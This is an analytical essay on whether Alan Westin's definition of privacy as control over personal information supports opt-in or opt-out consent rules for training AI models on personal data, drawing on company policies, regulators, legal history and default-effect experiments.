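# Alan Westin's claim of control over personal information as a basis for consent rules on AI training data

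## How personal data enters AI training and where consent can attach

Consent rules for AI training data determine whether a developer must ask people before using information about them to build an AI model, or need only let them refuse. Developers train chatbots and similar systems on enormous collections of text, images and other records. Because much of what people write is about people, some of this training data is personal data, meaning information relating to an identifiable person, such as a name in a local news story or an account of a divorce typed into a chatbot.

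Much of the case for asking for consent goes back to the American legal scholar Alan Westin, who in *Privacy and Freedom* (1967) defined privacy as people's claim to decide for themselves when, how and to what extent information about them reaches others. Writers usually trace the view of privacy as control to him. King and Meinhardt (2024), in *Rethinking Privacy in the AI Era*, find that existing privacy regulation rests on this view, but add that people's growing loss of control over their data has strained the idea.

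Ana, an invented example, chats most days with an AI assistant and posts holiday photographs publicly on a social network. Twelve years ago she wrote about her illness on a patients' forum, and last spring a friend named her in a post. Can Westin's claim justify a rule that makes developers ask Ana before they train on any of this? If they have already trained on it, what can her refusal still achieve?

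### How a language model is made

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". Early in training, the model's predictions are largely random. Training on millions of sentences gradually adjusts the weights until the model predicts "right", "around" and "back" as likely endings. OpenAI says the weights hold no copies of the sentences, although researchers have extracted some training text word for word from released models.

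Developers first collect a corpus. For GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, the corpus consisted of web pages from the non-profit Common Crawl, another web collection, two sets of books and the English Wikipedia, according to a law review article by Duffourc, Gerke and Kollnig. Developers get most such material by scraping, the automated copying of web pages in bulk. Scraping collects public LinkedIn profiles, Reddit discussions, photographs from Flickr, arrest reports and voter registration records. Developers also buy or license datasets and use data that their own users supply. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* gives the size of its training data as trillions of tokens.

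Filtering comes next. OpenAI removes duplicates, spam, hate speech and sites that compile personal information, and tries to reduce the personal information that remains. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, keeps its crawler away from password-protected pages, but acknowledges in its *Model training notice* that names, contact details and biographical information end up in the material incidentally. Ana's forum message could easily pass such filters because it is on a freely accessible page, is not spam, and may not contain her surname.

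In pretraining, the developer runs the filtered corpus through the model and computes the weights of a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, people rate the model's answers, specialists write sample answers, and the developer adjusts the weights again to make the model more useful. The use of conversations with users is most visible at this stage. OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* lists feedback from users whose settings permit it alongside feedback from staff and paid trainers. The boundary between stages is loose, however, because Anthropic reserves the right to use any personal data it holds at any stage. After post-training, the developer tests the model for safety and then releases it.

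Companies can keep collecting and reusing personal data for training after they release a model. Chatting with an assistant does not ordinarily change its weights, so what Ana types today can affect only a later model. Anthropic may use the same material again for newer versions, and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, describes its data collection as continuous, with no single start or end date.

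### Four kinds of personal data

Consent to the use of a record depends on who put it where the developer found it and whether the developer can reach the person it concerns. Chatbot conversations are the simplest case, because the company that trains the model also runs the user's account and can ask for consent at any time. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read 28 policy documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and concluded that all six train on consumers' chats by default. The evidence is weaker for Amazon, whose written policies do not mention chat training, so the researchers relied on a notice inside its chatbot. Barrett (2026), in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*, reported much the same of most major chatbots a year later. Chats can be unusually revealing, since someone who asks about an illness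 may also explain how she caught it, which a web form would be unlikely to ask.

When Ana posts on a platform whose owner trains models, she is writing for other people, unlike in her chats. Meta trains on public Facebook and Instagram posts as well as on conversations with its AI. It planned to start doing so for adult users in the European Union on 27 May 2025, according to *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), a notice from Hamburg's data protection authority, Datenschutz Hamburg. A German court text published by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW classifies profile pictures, comments, activity in public groups and reviews on Facebook's marketplace as public. It calls this material "First Party Data" and chats with Meta's AI "Flywheel-Daten". In *Meta to Use Facebook and Instagram Personal Data for AI Training*, Malta's data protection commissioner (IDPC) called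 training on material that people had shared for social interaction a substantial shift that may not be compatible with the original purpose.

A platform can also seek training data from other websites. In October 2026 Meta changed its terms for business accounts so that it could train on the content of websites connected to them. After a backlash it deleted the word "train" and postponed the change to 20 November, but the terms still give it wide latitude to use such content in developing products (Cole, 2026, *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*).

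Ana gets no notice about her old forum message, because the developer has no account to write to. OpenAI states that it may train on posts in public forums. A website's owner can turn away OpenAI's crawler with a robots.txt file, a short list of instructions for automated visitors, but Ana does not own the forum, and whoever does may have stopped looking after it years ago. Duffourc and colleagues discuss a close parallel, a Reddit user who describes her depression in a group for her city because she wants support there. She would hardly expect the post to join a training set. She also can't foresee how the post might affect her later. If she had mentioned a legal abortion and the procedure then became illegal, the post would carry a risk that didn't exist when she wrote it.

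The remaining source is what other people share about Ana. SWGfL, a British online safety charity, quotes Meta's explanation that it may process information about someone who appears in another user's image or whom another user mentions in a caption. The consumer organisation Which? told British users in *Facebook and Instagram plans to use UK posts to train AI models* that opting out does not keep a person out of the training data if friends have posted about them. Naidu (2025) found in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* that Facebook's revised privacy policy also covers what others tell Meta's AI about a user. So if Ana's friend asks a chatbot how to help Ana through her treatment, the friend can agree to training on the chat, but nobody has asked Ana, whose illness it describes. The information can also come from an institution's records. Photographs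 from a patient's medical record, for example, turned up in LAION, a public image dataset that developers have used to train image generators.

### Opt-in, opt-out, objection and withdrawal

An opt-in rule lets a developer use a person's data only if the person has agreed beforehand, while an opt-out rule lets the developer use it unless the person refuses. Ana is free to decide either way under both rules, but they differ in the default, which is what happens to her data if she does nothing. If she never opens her settings, her chats stay out of training under opt-in and go in under opt-out.

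Some AI companies have used opt-in rules for training data. King and colleagues found that OpenAI left its business customers out of training unless they chose to join, and that Google trained on the chats of 13-to-18-year-olds only if those users opted in. Anthropic had an opt-in rule for all consumer chats until August 2025. It then announced in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) that existing users would have to make a selection in a pop-up by 8 October to keep using Claude. Anthropic described this as giving users a choice, while King and colleagues class the new rule as opt-out. Neither description fits perfectly, because a user who ignores the question loses the service. How the pop-up presents the options therefore matters a good deal.

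People have a legal right to object to some uses of their data, whether or not a company offers a setting for it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, permits some uses without consent if the data user's legitimate interest outweighs the interests of the person concerned. OpenAI relies on this ground for the personal information in its training data. When a developer does so, the person can object and demand that the use stop. The right has limits. Anthropic says it will comply unless it can show compelling grounds that override the person's interests, and OpenAI assesses requests case by case.

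It also depends on geography. If Ana lives in Lisbon, she can fill in Meta's objection form, which asks for her reasons. Two Instagram users who described the process in 2026 both had their objections approved. If she lives in Chicago, she will not find the option. Cole, whose accounts are American, saw it only after routing her connection through London, and then got an error page with a notice that the form was for certain regions.

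In everyday use, "objection" and "opt-out" mean the same thing. In the September 2025 update to *Our statement on changes to LinkedIn AI data policy* (2024), the ICO, the British data protection regulator, welcomed LinkedIn's move to make it simpler for users to object "via opt-out settings". The two differ when a company removes its opt-out setting or never had one, because a European user can still object by writing to the company.

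People can withdraw only consent they have already given. King and Meinhardt describe consent as the strictest of the European grounds for using data, and one that people can later revoke. If Ana agreed to training on her chats, she can withdraw that consent. She never gave any developer permission to use the forum message, so she has no consent to withdraw there, and her remedy, if she has one, is to object.

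### When a refusal takes effect

Under opt-in, the developer needs Ana's agreement before training begins. The other forms of refusal can come at any time, and their effect depends on whether they come before or after a training run. Between collection and training, a developer that can find Ana's records can drop them from the dataset. After the run, the records have already influenced the weights. Windows Latest's *LinkedIn AI training on personal data* (2025) quotes LinkedIn as saying, "Opting out does not affect training that has already taken place."

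This explains why European authorities gave people a deadline for objecting, although the right to object has none. Datenschutz Hamburg told Facebook and Instagram users that they could object at any time, and IDPC told them to do it before the end of May 2025 if they wanted to protect their past posts. Both were correct. Ísland.is, the Icelandic government's portal, told readers in *Meta starts training its artificial intelligence* that Meta would treat silence as approval and that, unless they objected, their content might enter training data from which nobody could remove it.

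Refusing late still has some effect, because developers keep training new models and reuse old data when they do. Anthropic promises not to use deleted conversations in future training. It keeps chats for 30 days if the user declines training and for five years if the user allows it. According to its *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, Anthropic may still use chats flagged for safety review, including to train models its safeguards team uses, even if the user has declined training.

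Once a model is released, a person can also complain about its output. OpenAI accepts requests to remove certain personal information from ChatGPT's responses and asks for details such as the person's name, the relevant web addresses or examples of the output. Anthropic accepts requests to correct false statements about a person but warns that the complexity of the models may make correction impossible. To make a request about her forum message, Ana would probably first have to find a page she wrote twelve years ago or see an assistant mention her illness.

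## What Westin claimed in 1967, and what he did not

Westin's definition grew out of a study of surveillance. In 1962 the science and law committee of the New York City bar association began a formal four-year inquiry into privacy, with Westin as director of research. *Re-reading Westin* (Austin, 2019) quotes Westin as saying the public was alarmed by a "revolution in the techniques" with which public and private authorities could watch people. He wanted *Privacy and Freedom* to start a discussion of remedies rather than add to the denunciations of surveillance.

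Listening devices were the most familiar of these techniques. *Centralized Information Systems and the Legal Right to Privacy* (Meldman, 1969) shows from Supreme Court decisions that American law restrained police eavesdropping mainly where the officers had also trespassed. In 1928 the Court allowed a wiretap because the officers had never entered the defendant's premises. In 1961 it ruled against the police because their "spike mike", slipped under a baseboard from the building next door, had touched the heating duct of the defendant's home.

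Employers used personality tests to help choose staff, and these tests could reveal things that applicants had never decided to tell anyone and might not know themselves. Westin objected that such tests let an employer hide a disputable judgement behind "science" and "expertise". If an interviewer asked openly about religion or politics, the applicant could at least publicly dispute the employer's right to ask.

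The newest worry was the computerised data bank. In 1965 a committee of the Social Science Research Council proposed a National Data Center to combine statistics scattered across federal agencies. Edgar Dunn, who reviewed the plan for the Bureau of the Budget, neglected the question of privacy, according to Meldman. A House subcommittee took up the issue at hearings in the summer of 1966, and its chairman, Cornelius Gallagher, concluded that privacy was worth far more than the gains in planning and research. He feared that a permanent record of people's pasts would deny them the chance to make amends and start again.

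In all of these cases an authority obtains information that the person never offered to it. Ana's forum message is similar, because she wrote it for other patients. Her chats are different, because she types them to the company herself and can only complain about what it does with them next. Westin's definition does not cover complaints about later use as obviously as its reputation suggests.

### The whole definition

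Westin's definition of privacy is five sentences long, and people who cite it often stop after the first. That sentence defines privacy as a "claim" to decide for oneself "when, how, and to what extent" information about oneself reaches others, and it gives this claim to groups and institutions as well as to individuals. For example, Ana exercises this claim when she tells her sister about her illness this week but waits until next year to tell her employer, when she tells them in person rather than by email, and when she says that she is ill without naming the illness.

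Westin's 1967 sentence calls privacy a "claim". In *Social and Political Dimensions of Privacy*, Westin (2003) explained that a claim becomes a privacy right when law or social convention recognises it. The 1967 sentence therefore describes something that people ask for, and whether a legislature should grant it is a further question. Arguing directly from "privacy is control" to "developers must ask first" skips that question. Because the sentence also includes "institutions", a developer that refuses to list its training data might invoke it against Ana. When Westin restated the claim in 2003, he began with the individual, added social groups and associations, allowed government a limited and largely temporary privacy for its processes, and did not mention companies.

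In the second sentence of his definition, Westin also describes privacy as a person's "voluntary and temporary withdrawal" from society, by physical or psychological means, into one of four states. In solitude, nobody observes her. In intimacy, a small group shuts others out so that its members can speak frankly. In anonymity, she is in public among people who see her but do not know who she is. Westin borrowed from the sociologist Georg Simmel the figure of the stranger, to whom people can speak freely because he will not stay in their lives and has no authority over them. In reserve, she holds something back from people who know her. This depends on what Westin calls their "willing discretion", as when a colleague notices something and does not mention it.

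In 2001 Westin and the Harris polling firm asked Americans how much each state of privacy mattered to them. Intimacy was extremely important to 81 per cent, solitude to 66, reserve to 55 and anonymity to 47. Ana's forum message belongs with anonymity, the lowest-rated state, at least if she did not sign it with her full name. Her friend's post about her is a failure of discretion and so a loss of reserve. Her chats with the assistant probably feel like solitude, although a company stores them.

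The remaining three sentences deal with limits. Westin writes that the desire for privacy is "never absolute", because people want to take part in society just as strongly. Each person therefore keeps adjusting the balance between withdrawing and disclosing according to her surroundings and social norms, under pressure from other people's curiosity and from the surveillance that every society uses to enforce its norms. Austin gives the example of a house guest who would like an evening alone. Her hosts expect company, so she has to decide whether to disappoint them, and she can retreat only if there is a room with a door. Norms also vary from place to place. Westin compares the English, who get privacy through reserve, with Germans, who need doors, walls and trespass rules for it.

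### Where "complete control" comes from

Most readers see only the first sentence. *Social and Political Dimensions of Privacy* (Sowell, 2008), a set of discussion slides with the same title as Westin's article, gives that sentence alone as his definition. The IAPP, the professional association of privacy officers, which brought *Privacy and Freedom* back into print, quotes the same words and calls them a "control-based model". The blurb for a later reprint (Ig Publishing, 2015) describes Westin as arguing that citizens "retained control over how their personal data was used". Readers could easily conclude from these summaries that he wanted each person to have the final say over every use of their data.

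Westin's own text gives little support to the idea of complete control, because he puts each person's choice within limits that the individual does not set. A defender of complete control could fairly point out that "never absolute" describes the desire for privacy, not the claim to decide. On this view, even if nobody wants total privacy, each person should still be the only judge of how much she gets. Austin accepts a good part of this, since she reads the claim as one to choose our own balance between privacy and disclosure. But Westin distinguishes the balance each person strikes from a "social balance" between privacy and surveillance, which depends on the political system and differs even between democracies. In 2003 he wrote that individuals assert their claims within political and cultural limits. He thought democracies have to allow the disclosures that public affairs and fair business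 dealing require, and that officials have to be able to watch properly identified antisocial activity.

In the 2003 article Westin sorted the American privacy debate into three camps. People with a high-privacy position distrust organisations, put privacy first and want comprehensive laws. The limited-privacy camp usually ranks business efficiency and the protection of society above privacy and resists most new regulation. The balanced-privacy camp values privacy strongly but prefers laws aimed at demonstrated abuses, together with voluntary measures by organisations. Westin placed himself between the balanced and high positions, depending on the issue. He had advised both government and business, and in 1993 he had founded a research centre that he described as "privacy-sensitive but business-friendly". He wrote this account thirty-six years after the book, so it is weak evidence of what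 he believed in 1967, although the words "never absolute" do date from that year.

A consent rule for training data can therefore be faithful to Westin without giving people complete control, and it could make exceptions for, say, detecting abuse of a chatbot. The same point also means that Ana cannot win against a developer simply by saying that she wishes to decide, because on Westin's account society may weigh her wish against other things.

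### Personal information as property

The passage that best supports a consent rule is on pages 324 and 325, some three hundred pages after the definition. There Westin proposed that personal information, which he thought of as a person's right to make decisions about her own private personality, should be "defined as a property right". He wanted it to have due-process guarantees and restraints on interference by governments and companies, similar to those the law already provided for property.

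Ownership would give Ana something close to an opt-in rule. A stranger may not take her bicycle just because she has not objected. If she owned her forum message in the same way, a developer would need her permission before copying it, and her silence would count as a refusal.

The proposal made practical sense under the law of the time. In the wiretapping cases, the defendant's privacy had depended on whether the police had crossed a property line. Property law also offered a better remedy. Meldman explains that American courts usually awarded damages for an invasion of privacy after it happened and rarely issued an injunction, an order to stop a threatened invasion. He thought this was probably because judges saw privacy as a personal right, while most courts that could issue injunctions did so only to protect property. An order before the training run would help someone who wants to keep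 her data out of a model far more than a payment after it.

In *Personal Privacy in the Computer Age* (1969), the American law professor Arthur Miller complained, among other objections, that Westin had left the word "property" unexplained. The complaint is serious because ownership combines several powers, and Westin did not say which he meant. An owner can usually exclude others, charge for use, sell the thing outright and leave it to her heirs. Applied to AI training, the power to exclude leads to an opt-in rule and the power to charge leads to licence fees, while the power to sell suits a developer who might prefer to buy people's data with a single payment.

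Miller also argued that property law protects commodities, whereas the point of privacy is peace of mind. This difference affects how a loss is valued. According to Meldman, a person whose privacy had been invaded could recover substantial damages without proving financial loss, because the injury was emotional distress. The market price of one forum message among trillions of tokens would be close to nothing. If a model later revealed Ana's illness to her employer, a sum based on that price would be far too small to compensate her for the distress.

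His remaining objection was that ownership puts the burden of protection on the individual, while the organisation that wants the information has the leverage. Meldman's discussion of consent from the same year supports him. Job applicants answered sensitive and sometimes irrelevant questions on questionnaires because they knew that leaving blanks would annoy the person making the decision. Meldman found it hard to call such answers voluntary, yet the law almost always inferred consent from them. People also couldn't easily find out when an organisation had passed their information on. An AI company that lets users refuse training and keep the service puts much less pressure on them than an employer puts on applicants. But Ana would still have to discover that a developer had copied her forum message.

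In *Information Privacy/Information Property* (2000), the legal scholar Jessica Litman argued that property rights would encourage people to sell their data and increase the trade in it, because owning something makes it easier to sell. Her argument exposes a tension within Westin's book. He describes people as continually adjusting how much they disclose, but a seller who has given up title can no longer do so. If Ana sold her chat history for ten dollars this year and fell ill next year, she would no longer have a say over it. If she had instead consented to its use, she could withdraw that consent, at least under European law.

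Property still has advantages despite these criticisms. An owner may refuse for any reason or for none. Austin contrasts a homeowner with someone who sues over an intrusion, who will succeed only if a reasonable person would find it highly offensive. Meta's objection form asks Europeans for their reasons, which an owner would not have to give. Property rights also bind strangers, including a company with which Ana has no account or contract. To address Litman's worry, legislators could forbid the sale of personal information, or make every permission revocable, and still let people exclude others.

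But a property right in personal information would bind everyone, not only AI developers. If Ana owned the facts about herself, a friend would need her permission to mention her, and a journalist would need it to report on her. Westin's definition, which takes other people's interests into account, seems to allow far less control than that. The useful parts of the property idea are the right to refuse without giving reasons and the ability to get a court order in time. A statute could provide both without giving anyone ownership of facts.

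### Control without privacy

Philosophers have a simpler objection to defining privacy as control. Suppose Ana publishes her medical file, broadcasts her evenings on video and agrees to every request to train on her data. She has determined for herself when, how and to what extent others learn about her, so if privacy is control, she has lost no privacy. Most people would say she has used her control to give her privacy away.

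The case for control rests partly on examples of people who are isolated but cannot control who has access to them. Charles Fried, an early advocate of the idea, thought it would be ironic to speak of the privacy of a man alone on a desert island, since privacy involves being able to let others in or keep them out. Beate Rössler makes a similar point about someone who has fallen into a crevice where nobody can see or reach them. Austin is not persuaded, because we could equally say that the person in the crevice has privacy but did not choose it and does not value it.

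Westin recognized that a person can reveal so much that she has no private life left, and he therefore listed self-disclosure among the threats to privacy. He thought the damage could spread: "those who tell all prompt others to ask all." Austin resolves this tension between control and privacy by treating privacy as both a claim and a state. The claim is to choose one's own balance between privacy and disclosure, and the states of privacy one can choose are solitude, intimacy, anonymity and reserve. She argues from this that the law should secure meaningful choices, which requires that those states be available.

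In AI training, a person can easily have her claim respected and still lose the state of privacy, or the reverse. If Ana agrees to everything and a later model reveals her illness to a stranger, the developer has respected her claim but she has lost her anonymity. If a developer takes her forum message without asking and the model never reveals any of it, she may have lost her say but remained as anonymous as before. A consent rule acts directly only on the claim. How well it protects the state depends on what people agree to and what the model later does. Someone who favours consent rules can reply that an adult who freely gives up her privacy has not been wronged. That seems right for Ana's own chats, but the reply is much weaker if her chats also describe her friends.

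### Whether training communicates anything

Westin wrote of information "communicated to others", and in 1967 the others were mostly people, such as a boss, a detective or a clerk with access to a file. Training is different, since a person's message only adjusts a model's weights very slightly. If no model ever repeats the message and no employee ever reads it, it is not clear that it has been communicated to anyone.

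On a narrow reading of Westin's definition, information is communicated only when somebody learns something. The rest of the definition fits this reading well. All four of Westin's states of privacy shield a person from other people, and Austin emphasises that Westin cares about who has the information and how that person is related to the one it concerns. His treatment of opinion polls also supports this reading. He considered whether pollsters, who persuade people to reveal private thoughts, were a threat to privacy. He decided that reputable ones were not, because they promised confidentiality and kept the promise, the interviewer was a stranger who would remain one, and nobody would use the answers against the respondent. Austin infers that, on Westin's account, some kinds of data collection that yield social insights may not be a privacy problem at all.

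Meldman made a similar distinction between two kinds of data centre. In an intelligence centre, an official could look up a named citizen. A statistical centre would hold much the same records but release only facts about groups. As long as the records stayed secure, he thought even old or mistaken ones posed no threat to anyone's privacy. A model that has learned from thousands of posts how patients describe a disease has much in common with the statistical centre if nobody can use it to find out anything about Ana.

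On a broad reading, the developer is one of the "others" in Westin's claim. When its crawler copies the forum, information about Ana passes to a company she has never dealt with, whatever the company does next. Westin's 2003 restatement supports this reading, because there the claim also covers when others will obtain the information and "what uses will be made of it". Training is a use. Meldman reports a similar legal rule, that consent covers only the use to which the person consented. The date of this evidence weakens it, because the 1967 sentence does not mention use.

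Even the passage on polls gives the narrow reading only limited support. Westin excused the pollsters on the condition that the respondent knew she was talking to an interviewer, had been promised anonymity and could expect no harm from her answers. Ana had no such assurance when a crawler copied her forum message, and the company that stores her chats knows whose account they came from. Gallagher's subcommittee was equally wary of the statistical centre because it had to keep people's identities to match their records, so somebody could turn it into an intelligence centre. Language models present a comparable risk, since researchers have recovered passages of training text from released models.

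A developer's obligation to Ana depends on which reading is correct. On the broad reading, it must deal with her claim when it copies her data, and a model that never reveals anything about her does not make up for failing to ask. On the narrow reading, her claim depends on the chance that the model will reveal something, and a developer that could rule this out would not need her consent. The broad reading suits collection better, because copying a page to a company's servers is a transfer from one party to another on any ordinary understanding. The narrow reading is more convincing for the weights, which may contain nothing about Ana that anyone could learn. A rule that requires consent before collection therefore has firmer support in Westin than one that treats every trained model as a continuing disclosure.

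### Fair information practices

Within a few years, Westin's claim entered American policy in a different form. Daniel Solove, who wrote the introduction to the 2015 reprint, says in TeachPrivacy's *Alan Westin Privacy and Freedom* that Westin's book enormously influenced the privacy debate of the 1970s, when experts developed the principles of fair information practice. Fred Cate, in a foreword that the IAPP quotes, sees its influence in almost all the data protection laws that countries have adopted since 1967.

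Westin and a colleague then examined, for the National Academy of Sciences, how 55 advanced organisations used computers to handle personal data. In their 1972 report, they found that computers had not yet changed much, mainly because processing and storage were expensive and organisations guarded their databases from competitors. They predicted that falling costs would remove these obstacles and recommended a privacy code. Congress had already passed a narrower law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which gave people notice of credit reports and a right to see and correct them. On Westin's account, the Act did not try to set standards of relevance or privacy for credit reporting.

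In 1973 an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare published a general framework, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) republishes the chapter that gives the committee's reasons. The committee considered several definitions of privacy as control, including Westin's, and objected that they all gave the individual sole power to decide. Records usually come from dealings in which the person and the organisation both have an interest, such as a loan or a course of treatment. The committee reasoned that people who want such dealings, and the organisations they deal with, must expect to share control over the records.

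From this the committee derived five principles:

- No organisation may keep a system of personal records whose very existence is secret.
- People must be able to find out what information about them is in a record and how the organisation uses it.
- People must be able to prevent information obtained for one purpose from serving another without their consent.
- People must be able to correct or amend a record about them.
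- Organisations must make sure that the data are reliable for their intended use and take precautions against misuse.

Westin described the result as combining privacy standards with due process, consumer rights and equality protections. Most of it concerns how organisations behave, and only the principle about new purposes gives the individual a veto.

That principle also partly serves the same purpose as tact between friends. A woman who confides in a colleague can usually tell from the relationship how widely the colleague will share what she said. She cannot tell this with a large organisation because, as Austin notes, drawing on the legal scholar Robert Post, such relationships are too thin to sustain rules of civility. A company that states its purpose and keeps to it supplies some of the missing context. Austin doubts that this amounts to reserve, since the organisation largely writes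 the terms and the individual has to work out what they mean.

Congress applied the framework to federal agencies in the Privacy Act of 1974. A commission created by the same Act studied private companies and in 1977 advised against a single federal law for them, preferring state laws and voluntary measures. Westin called fair information practices the dominant American approach for the next three decades.

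The principle about new purposes is the part of this history closest to AI training, because a chat that Ana began to get help is then used to build a product. Its wording can support two different rules. A company that trains on chats unless users switch the setting off can argue that it gave them a way to prevent the new use, while a user who never saw the setting can argue that she did not consent.

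## Opt-in or opt-out, and how much the default decides

Westin described privacy as people's claim to determine for themselves what others learn about them, but he did not write what should happen when a person has not chosen. Most users of AI assistants have probably neither agreed to training on their chats nor refused it, so the company has to treat their silence as either consent or refusal.

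### Two arguments from the same definition

The case for opt-in starts from the word "determine" in Westin's definition of privacy. A user who has never seen the training setting has made no decision about it. If the company trains its next model on her chats anyway, it has decided for her when and how to use them, and how much of them to use. Every chat in the training data is there by its writer's choice only if the company has to ask first.

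Opponents answer that opt-in also decides for silent people, because it keeps their chats out. A user who would be glad to help improve the model but never opens her settings has determined nothing under either rule. Supporters can reply that Westin's claim is about information reaching others, so leaving it where it is requires no decision. This reply works well for a forum post that no developer has copied yet. It is weaker for chats, because Ana has already sent them to the company. For chats, the case for opt-in has to rest on Westin's 2003 wording about uses or on the 1973 principle about new purposes.

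The case for opt-out is that leaving a setting alone can be a decision. Ana, for example, decides to keep her gym membership each month she doesn't cancel it. If she knows that her chats train the model and that one click would stop it, and she leaves the setting on, it would be strange to say the company chose for her. This fits Westin's account reasonably well, since the people he describes constantly adjust what they disclose and seldom announce it. But people also keep memberships because they forget to cancel. The argument holds only if Ana knows about the use, can refuse easily and loses nothing else by refusing.

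Around 2000, Fred Cate and Michael Staten went further in *The Fallacy of "Opt-In"*, arguing that opt-in gives people no more privacy than opt-out. Cate is the law professor who wrote a foreword to Westin's book, and Staten ran a university centre for research on credit. Their paper was published by the National Retail Federation, a trade body for American retailers, whose members had an interest in using customer data for marketing. Cate and Staten reason that under both rules the customer has the "final say" over whether a company uses her information. They argue that opt-in costs more because the company has to contact everybody, while opt-out lets the people who care come forward.

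Their main evidence is the experience of the telephone company US West, which tried to get its customers' permission to use their calling patterns for marketing. It spent almost $30 per customer contacted and needed an average of 4.8 calls per household to reach an adult who could consent. In a third of the households, it never reached one. The figures come from the company's own brief in a lawsuit against a federal opt-in rule, which the court struck down in 1999.

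Little of this cost carries over to chatbots. US West had to telephone people, whereas an AI company can ask its users on screen for almost nothing. The loss of data does carry over, because a company that needs users to opt in will train on fewer chats.

That loss also shows the weakness of the claim that both rules protect people equally. If the same people ended up in the data under either rule, opt-in would add only the cost of asking. Cate and Staten expect it to cost far more because it shuts off information about everyone who doesn't respond. The two rules therefore give customers equal control only if they state a choice. Cate and Staten also accept that opt-in may be right for data collected from children online and for the release of medical records. Ana's questions about her treatment are not legally medical records, but they may reveal as much, and an ordinary training setting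 treats them the same as her requests for recipes.

### A million users

Suppose a million people use an assistant and 10 per cent of them change the training setting, whichever way the company has set it. Under opt-in, 100,000 people contribute their chats, compared with 900,000 under opt-out. The difference of 800,000 people comes entirely from the default, since their preferences are the same in both cases.

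Whether that is a problem depends on what the people who keep the default want. Suppose that half of the million would agree to training if asked, and that only people who dislike the default change it. Under opt-in, 100,000 of the 500,000 willing users switch training on, and the company leaves out the other 400,000. Under opt-out, 100,000 of the 500,000 unwilling users switch it off, and the company trains on the chats of the other 400,000. Either way, 400,000 people get an outcome they don't want. If fewer than half of the users are willing, fewer people get an unwanted outcome under opt-in, and if more than half are, fewer do under opt-out.

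But including an unwilling user is a worse mistake than leaving out a willing one. A willing user who is left out can switch the setting on later and has lost very little, while an unwilling user cannot easily get her chats out of a model that has already learned from them. Someone who thinks it three times as bad to include an unwilling person as to leave out a willing one should prefer opt-out only if more than 70 per cent of users are willing. At exactly 70 per cent, opt-in leaves out 600,000 willing people and opt-out includes 200,000 unwilling ones, so the two rules are equally bad if each unwilling person counts three times.

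Westin's claim supports some extra weight of this kind because it concerns information released against a person's wishes, but it doesn't determine how much. The example also relies on guesses that few people change a default and that a specific share of people is willing to have their data used.

### Experiments on defaults

Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002), in *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, tested the first guess with two online experiments on whether people would let a website contact them again. They drew participants from an online panel of more than 30,000 people, which resembled the American internet population of the time. The experiments varied whether the question asked people if they wanted to be contacted or if they wanted not to be, and what happened to people who did nothing.

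When people had to pick an answer, 88.5 per cent accepted contact under the positive wording and 70.8 per cent under the negative one. When doing nothing counted as refusing, acceptance fell to between 44 and 60 per cent, depending on the wording. When doing nothing counted as accepting, it rose by at most about six percentage points. Johnson and colleagues concluded that the effects of the wording and the default add up.

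These numbers are awkward for supporters of opt-in, because most people said yes when they had to answer. The opt-out default therefore came closer to what people chose. But an email from a website is a small matter, and people may feel differently about a year of private conversations.

The default effect is also in some doubt. In *Defaults versus framing*, Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023) repeated the study and found no evidence for the effect. They had registered their plan beforehand, which prevents researchers from choosing a favourable analysis once they have seen the data. FORRT's *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists this failure and one other attempt with mixed results.

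In a later online experiment, *Reconsidering Privacy Choices*, participants made real decisions about whether to log in, which would link sensitive things they had disclosed to their personal information. They logged in significantly less often when they had to make an active choice, or when the default protected their privacy, than when the default was to log in. In the website study, by contrast, most people who had to choose accepted contact. The sensitivity of the information may explain the difference. The researchers had expected people to become less susceptible to defaults with practice, but repetition made the effect stronger. That is worrying for AI companies' users, who face consent questions on almost every website they visit.

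All of these experiments concern websites, so they do not show how many chatbot users would switch training on or off. They also leave out companies' efforts to influence that choice. In *Why Not Privacy by Default?* (2014), the law professor Lauren Willis argues that the strength of a default depends on whether firms want people to keep it. Firms protect a default that suits them, and people who would leave it if they understood it stay put. When the law imposes a default that firms dislike, they campaign to get people out of it, and many people leave who would have stayed if they had understood it. Willis calls the first kind too sticky and the second too slippery. Her examples of failure include the American default rules on sharing financial information and on overdrafts. She also gives two successes, automatic enrolment in retirement savings plans and the register of people who do not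 want telemarketing calls.

If Willis is right, the million users in my example would not behave as I assumed, because a company under an opt-in rule would not settle for 10 per cent agreeing. It might show a pop-up every week until people gave in. Suppose 600,000 users eventually click yes but only 500,000 are willing. Then the training data includes data from at least 100,000 unwilling people, which the rule was meant to keep out. Legislators can regulate how a company asks, for instance by requiring that refusing be as easy as agreeing, but Willis expects firms with enough money and motive to find ways around such rules.

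### What Westin told Congress

Westin spent decades studying the second guess, about how many people are willing. On 8 May 2001 he testified before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives as the academic adviser to 45 national privacy surveys. *Opinion Surveys* (2001), the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's record of the hearing, contains his spoken and written statements.

Westin divided American consumers into three groups. Privacy fundamentalists, about 25 per cent, rejected the benefits that companies offered for their data and wanted legislation. Westin wrote that they "want only opt-in". The privacy unconcerned, 12 per cent, would hand over their information for almost any benefit. The remaining 63 per cent, roughly 125 million adults, were privacy pragmatists. According to Westin, pragmatists ask what they gain by giving information, what they risk, what safeguards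 the company offers, and whether they trust it. If they want the benefit but don't trust the company, they want a law.

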